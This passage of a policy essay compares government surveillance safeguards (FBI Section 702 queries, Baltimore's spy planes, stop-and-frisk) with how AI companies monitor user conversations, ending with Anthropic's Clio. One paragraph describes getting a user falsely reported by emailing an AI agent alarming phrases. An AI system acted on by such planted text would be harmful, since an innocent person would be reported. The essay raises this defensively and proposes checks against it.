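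FBI staff already had to justify searches about Americans, but they could pick a stock reason from a menu. The court doubted that this worked, so the FBI made them type out the facts. Some then found ways to read the results without entering a reason, and since 2023 they have had to enter the reason before the search runs. A 2024 law added that a lawyer or supervisor must approve nearly every search about an American, and that the Justice Department must audit every one.

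These changes appear to have worked. In 2021, about 9.4 per cent of the searches the department reviewed failed the legal standard. In the year after the 2024 law took effect, 68 of about 9,089 recorded searches about Americans failed it, or 0.7 per cent. More than half of those were typing errors, and only 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. Searches of long lists produced tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021, but reviewers found only two once a lawyer had to approve every list.

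The inspector general couldn't separate the effects of reforms that came so close together, and relied on the department's own judgement of which searches were lawful. Still, the result for long lists is good evidence for prior approval, because it concerns the specific practice the rule targeted. A 2026 report from the PCLOB, a federal privacy watchdog, also credits prior approval with reducing violations.

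The reforms may have deterred or delayed useful searches. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that the official count of searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. It then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The counts alone can't show whether the missing searches were useful, but some officials told the inspector general they feared staff were no longer running searches they should. Requests to search for politicians or journalists, which the FBI's deputy director must approve, sometimes waited for weeks or months.

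### Searches that nobody counted

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of an FBI tool that let staff choose people from a list of those who had communicated with a target, and then read their messages. The FBI didn't count this as a search, so staff recorded no reasons and sought no approval, and nobody audited what they did, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the true number of searches in 2024 is probably unknowable.

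Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told CyberScoop that most of the uncounted searches would probably have been lawful, because staff were narrowing results they could already see. He conceded that no data confirms this.

The department told the court that it had switched off the tool in early 2025. But in March 2026 the court reportedly found that the FBI was using a similar tool without following the rules, and that other agencies had such tools too. The administration planned to appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a more reassuring account, in which the FBI now treats use of the filter as a series of separate searches, which it records and restricts.

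The government's fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, reports 98.9 per cent compliance, but that figure covers only searches that the FBI itself identified as being about Americans. It could stay high even if staff often broke the rules using a tool whose searches weren't counted. GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, found a similar weakness in the FBI's "assessments", a type of early inquiry. The FBI relies on staff to report when they break the rules for assessments, and acknowledges that this probably undercounts violations.

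An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by logging every account that a safety reviewer opens but forgetting to log engineers' use of a debugging tool that shows the same conversations.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the surveillance has continued. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that collection may continue until the court's last annual approval expires, and that companies must still hand over messages. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of 20 November, the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups, who have long sought a warrant requirement, opposed renewal without major reforms.

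### Do people censor themselves?

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, that revealed mass surveillance of the internet. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied whether people then read less about terrorism. He tracked, from January 2012 to August 2014, the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He took the subjects from a list of keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

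Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after the revelations, depending on the comparison, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Penney found no similar drop in groups of articles on less sensitive subjects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also made fewer Google searches that they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

Penney's study is limited because it covers a single event, and the news also affects how many people look up terrorism in any month. He left the article on Hamas out of part of the analysis because fighting in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. His data also excluded visits from mobile phones at a time when many readers were switching to them. That switch should have reduced views of the comparison articles as well, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. View counts also don't show who stayed away,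 so they can't distinguish a drop in visits from students, which would be a loss, from a drop in visits from bomb-makers, which few people would regret.

People reveal more when they write to a chatbot than when they open an encyclopedia article, so the effect on AI users could be larger. A company could measure it better than Penney could by showing a prominent monitoring notice to a randomly chosen tenth of new users, then comparing how often they and the other new users ask about depression, drugs or domestic violence. If those who see the notice ask much less, the scan is discouraging people from seeking help, which should count against it even if it catches some threats.

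### Pretexts, bias and false reports

The New York police stops that a judge condemned in *Floyd* show how unequal targeting can be when officers choose whom to stop. About 83 per cent of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic, although those groups made up just over half of the city's population. Officers found a weapon in 1.0 per cent of stops of Black people, 1.1 per cent of stops of Hispanic people and 1.4 per cent of stops of white people. The lower rates for Black and Hispanic people suggest that officers stopped them on weaker evidence. The judge found that the city had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

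Even a precise trigger can serve as a pretext if many people set it off. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes officers in Washington became suspicious of two young Black men in a truck. The driver waited too long at a junction, turned without signalling and sped away. The officers stopped him, supposedly to warn him about his driving, and found crack cocaine. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the stop was lawful, whatever the officers' real motive, because the driver had broken traffic rules.

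The builders' merchant could have the same problem if its rule allowed a review whenever someone used the agent outside office hours. Anyone could check whether that had happened, but half the staff might do it in a normal month, and a manager could then review only the employees he disliked. The merchant should review everyone who sets off the trigger, or choose among them by lottery, and check whether some groups set it off more often than others.

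Software makes selective enforcement easier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* argues that AI surveillance concentrates power in fewer people and weakens the checks on them. New York's police stops needed thousands of officers, any of whom could have objected, but a few engineers could redirect a scanner towards a political group without anyone else at the company noticing.

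False reports are another danger. In December 2017, a man in Los Angeles called the police in Wichita, Kansas, and falsely claimed to have shot his father and to be holding his family hostage. He gave the address of Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the video-game quarrel that led to the call. An officer shot and killed Finch at his front door. The caller later received a 20-year prison sentence.

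An AI company that reports users to the police gives malicious people another way to get someone reported. They could type threats into someone else's unlocked laptop, or email an agent a message full of alarming phrases so that its owner's session is flagged. The email trick works whether the company scans everything or uses a narrow trigger. As with a hijacked account, a reviewer should check who wrote the words before making a referral. The company should also record who made each complaint, so that it can recognise someone who repeatedly makes false ones.

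### Baltimore's surveillance planes

On 1 May 2020 Baltimore began a six-month trial of aerial surveillance. Cameras on planes photographed the city once a second during the day, with each image covering about 32 square miles. People appeared only as blurred dots. After a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts could track the dots near the scene to see where they had come from and where they went afterwards. The programme kept its recordings for 45 days.

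The city ended the programme in 2021. Later that year, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, the federal appeals court for the region held by eight votes to seven that using the recordings without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The majority reasoned that the police could often identify the person a dot represented, for example from the house where it began and ended the day.

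Slobogin (2023) argues in *Administrative Regulation of Programmatic Policing* that the programme was unlawful but the court gave the wrong reason. The police can't get a warrant before there is a crime or a suspect, so a warrant requirement would rule out any programme of this kind. He thinks the judges confused collecting the images with using them to track someone. A judge can decide whether officers have grounds to trace one person, but a warrant hearing is a poor way to decide how long to keep everyone's images or which crimes justify using them.

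For Slobogin, the real fault was that the police had too much control over the rules. They held public meetings, and a city board approved the contract, but the city council never debated or authorised the programme. He would allow surveillance of large numbers of innocent people only if it met three conditions:

1. A legislature has authorised it.
2. The police have published draft rules, taken public comments and adopted final rules that survive close review by a court.
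3. Officers apply the rules evenly, with little discretion.

If a programme met these conditions, he would not require a warrant to collect the data. He also helped draft principles for the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under these principles, a written policy should name the specific harm and the people the programme covers. The police should then examine everyone in the group, a random or neutral selection of them, or a subgroup they have a sound basis for considering riskier. The last option needs particular care, because the New York police also believed they were concentrating on people more likely to be dangerous.

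Judge Wilkinson, dissenting in the Baltimore case, pointed out that the mayor, community leaders and a group representing 100 churches had supported the surveillance planes. He objected that the ruling denied a say to the people most affected by the violence. But the public can support a program that abuses a minority, so a vote can't replace the requirement to treat people evenly.

Slobogin's approach would also require the police to wait for legislators' permission. At present, they can usually continue monitoring if legislators do nothing. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* reports that no statute governs the American police centres that combine live video with other sensors, although Chicago's network alone has more than 32,000 linked cameras.

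Friedman and Stein's distinction between cause and generality helps show where a warrant belongs. Baltimore's cameras recorded everyone, so the recording had to treat everyone alike. When an analyst followed one person's dot home, the police needed cause because they were singling that person out. The FBI's search for the 19,000 campaign donors had neither safeguard, since it covered only one politician's supporters and the FBI lacked specific facts about each donor.

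An AI company moves from searching everyone to searching for one person when an employee types a user's name into the stored conversations.

### Who plays the legislature's part at a company?

Users can't vote out the managers who write a company's monitoring rules. The workplace offers the best substitute for that vote. In Germany, if staff have elected a works council, their employer generally needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. But the council doesn't represent the customers and suppliers whose messages an agent also reads.

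A provider could give similar power to an outside board. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial model. It can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, but its policy recommendations aren't binding. A monitoring board would need binding power over policy, because its most important job would be to approve or reject new purposes for a scan. It would also need funding that the provider couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome decision.

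A company could also copy the public comment process by publishing a proposed change, explaining the reasons, waiting a month and answering the main objections. The company would judge its own answers, which weakens this limit. But publishing a rule has legal value in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice.

The legislature should decide the questions with the most serious consequences, such as when a company may send a conversation to the police. The EU's rules on scanning messages for child abuse show that a law can also set retention limits and require published error rates. No parliament could approve every change to a classifier, so a board or works council would still have to decide many of them.

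Slobogin quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1949 that officials should have to impose on everyone the rules they would impose on a minority. That gives powerful people a reason to object to bad rules. This protection is weak at AI companies, because large customers can negotiate shorter data retention while ordinary users get the standard terms. A board should ask which customers have exemptions before it approves a rule for everyone else.

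### Which limits stop which abuses?

No single limit addresses every abuse, and some limits depend on others. The table includes prior approval because the FBI's experience is unusually good evidence for it.

| Limit | What it helps to prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed purposes | Gradual expansion to new kinds of wrongdoing | Bias within a permitted purpose |
| Bar on secondary use | Safety data reaching marketing, managers or prosecutors | Curious staff who read but don't pass anything on |
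| Short retention | Searches of old messages, new uses by later owners | Misuse before deletion |
| Prior approval with a written reason | Careless searches, mass searches of names | Pretexts that the approver shares |
| Logged access | Snooping by staff who fear discovery | Searches through tools outside the log |
| Outside audit | Abuse that managers tolerate | Anything missing from the records |
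| Notice to those reviewed | Secret targeting | Self-censorship, which it may increase |
| Appeal | Lasting penalties from mistakes and malicious reports | Reviews the user never hears about |
| Published figures | Unnoticed growth, unequal targeting of groups | Abuse of one person |

A *fixed purpose* works better when software enforces it. The 2024 law bars the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions such as threats to life. If an employee selects that purpose, the FBI's system blocks the search. A dishonest employee could select another purpose but would have to invent facts in writing.

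A *bar on secondary use* also depends on honesty about motives. In 2021, the FBI reported that over three months it had run no searches about Americans solely for evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity". The bar is easier to check if it names forbidden recipients, because a company can more easily prove that its advertising department received no safety data than that nobody had advertising in mind. A similar bar would have stopped the hospital in *Ferguson* from giving its patients' drug test results to the police.

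*Short retention* is the one limit that doesn't rely on anyone behaving well after the data is deleted. But it can destroy evidence that an auditor or a wrongly accused user needs. A company can reduce this conflict by deleting ordinary conversations quickly but storing access logs, which show who opened them, for several years.

*Access logs* should record every route to the data. The American Law Institute's principles call for an unalterable record of who looked, when, why and by what method. Logs should also include refused requests. The FBI recorded the sensitive searches that its deputy director approved but not those he rejected, so it couldn't show the inspector general what the approval process had prevented.

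*Outside audit* matters because an organisation can weaken its own auditors. The FBI set up an internal audit office in 2020, but it consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025, staff learned that the office would lose its separate status and its senior post. An AI company's auditor should have a fixed budget, and it should have direct access to the database so that it can look for searches missing from the log.

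Users should get both *notice* of a decision and a chance to *appeal* it to someone who took no part in making it. Neither helps much after a referral to the police, who may arrive before the user can reply. A second reviewer therefore has to check the decision before a referral is made, to provide some of the protection of an appeal.

*Published figures* can mislead if the company decides what to count, as the FBI's totals for 2024 did. They are most useful when an auditor confirms the total. If the company doesn't collect information about race or religion, its figures can't fully reveal racial or religious bias. But it could test the scanner on invented conversations that differ only in a name or dialect.

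### Clio, a scan that reports only on groups

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that studies how people use Claude without showing analysts individual conversations. Its paper, *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*, sets out the process:

1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and records features of each, such as the language and topic. It writes a short summary that is meant to leave out names and other identifying details.
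2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are close together.
3. Claude gives each group a title and description, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations. Claude checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.
5. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

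An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with a particular kind of tax form, but not who they are or what they earn.

To test Clio's privacy protections, Anthropic had Claude look for identifying information at each stage, and found that almost none remained at the end. Anthropic also tested Clio's accuracy on invented conversations whose topics were already known. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

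A weakness of the privacy test is that Claude checked its own removal of private details, so it could miss an identifying detail, such as an unusual job title, at both steps. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a stricter alternative, Urania. It uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. This protection doesn't depend on a model spotting every private detail, but it adds randomness that makes the results less precise.

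Anthropic has used Clio to find its own scanners' mistakes. Some classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, and had missed sexual content when users asked Claude to translate it. This is a good use of group reports because it could let employees discover that a scanner keeps misclassifying the work of novelists or doctors without having to read that work. Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude, and for a 2025 study of how people turn to Claude for emotional support.

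Those later projects put users' conversations to new uses, though much milder ones than the FBI's. A report that many programmers use Claude to fix errors is unlikely to hurt any of them. A report on a small group could do more harm, for example by showing that workers at one factory were discussing a strike. The company should therefore set the minimum group size with the smallest identifiable community in mind, and decide in advance which subjects Clio may not report on.

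Clio's results are also sometimes used to identify individual accounts. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines, and the company removed them. Tracing the pattern back to those accounts singled people out, so that step needs a written reason, approval and a log entry, like any other decision to inspect an account.

Group reports like Clio's can't replace a scan for planned violence. Clio hides small groups to protect privacy, so it would probably also hide one person preparing an attack.
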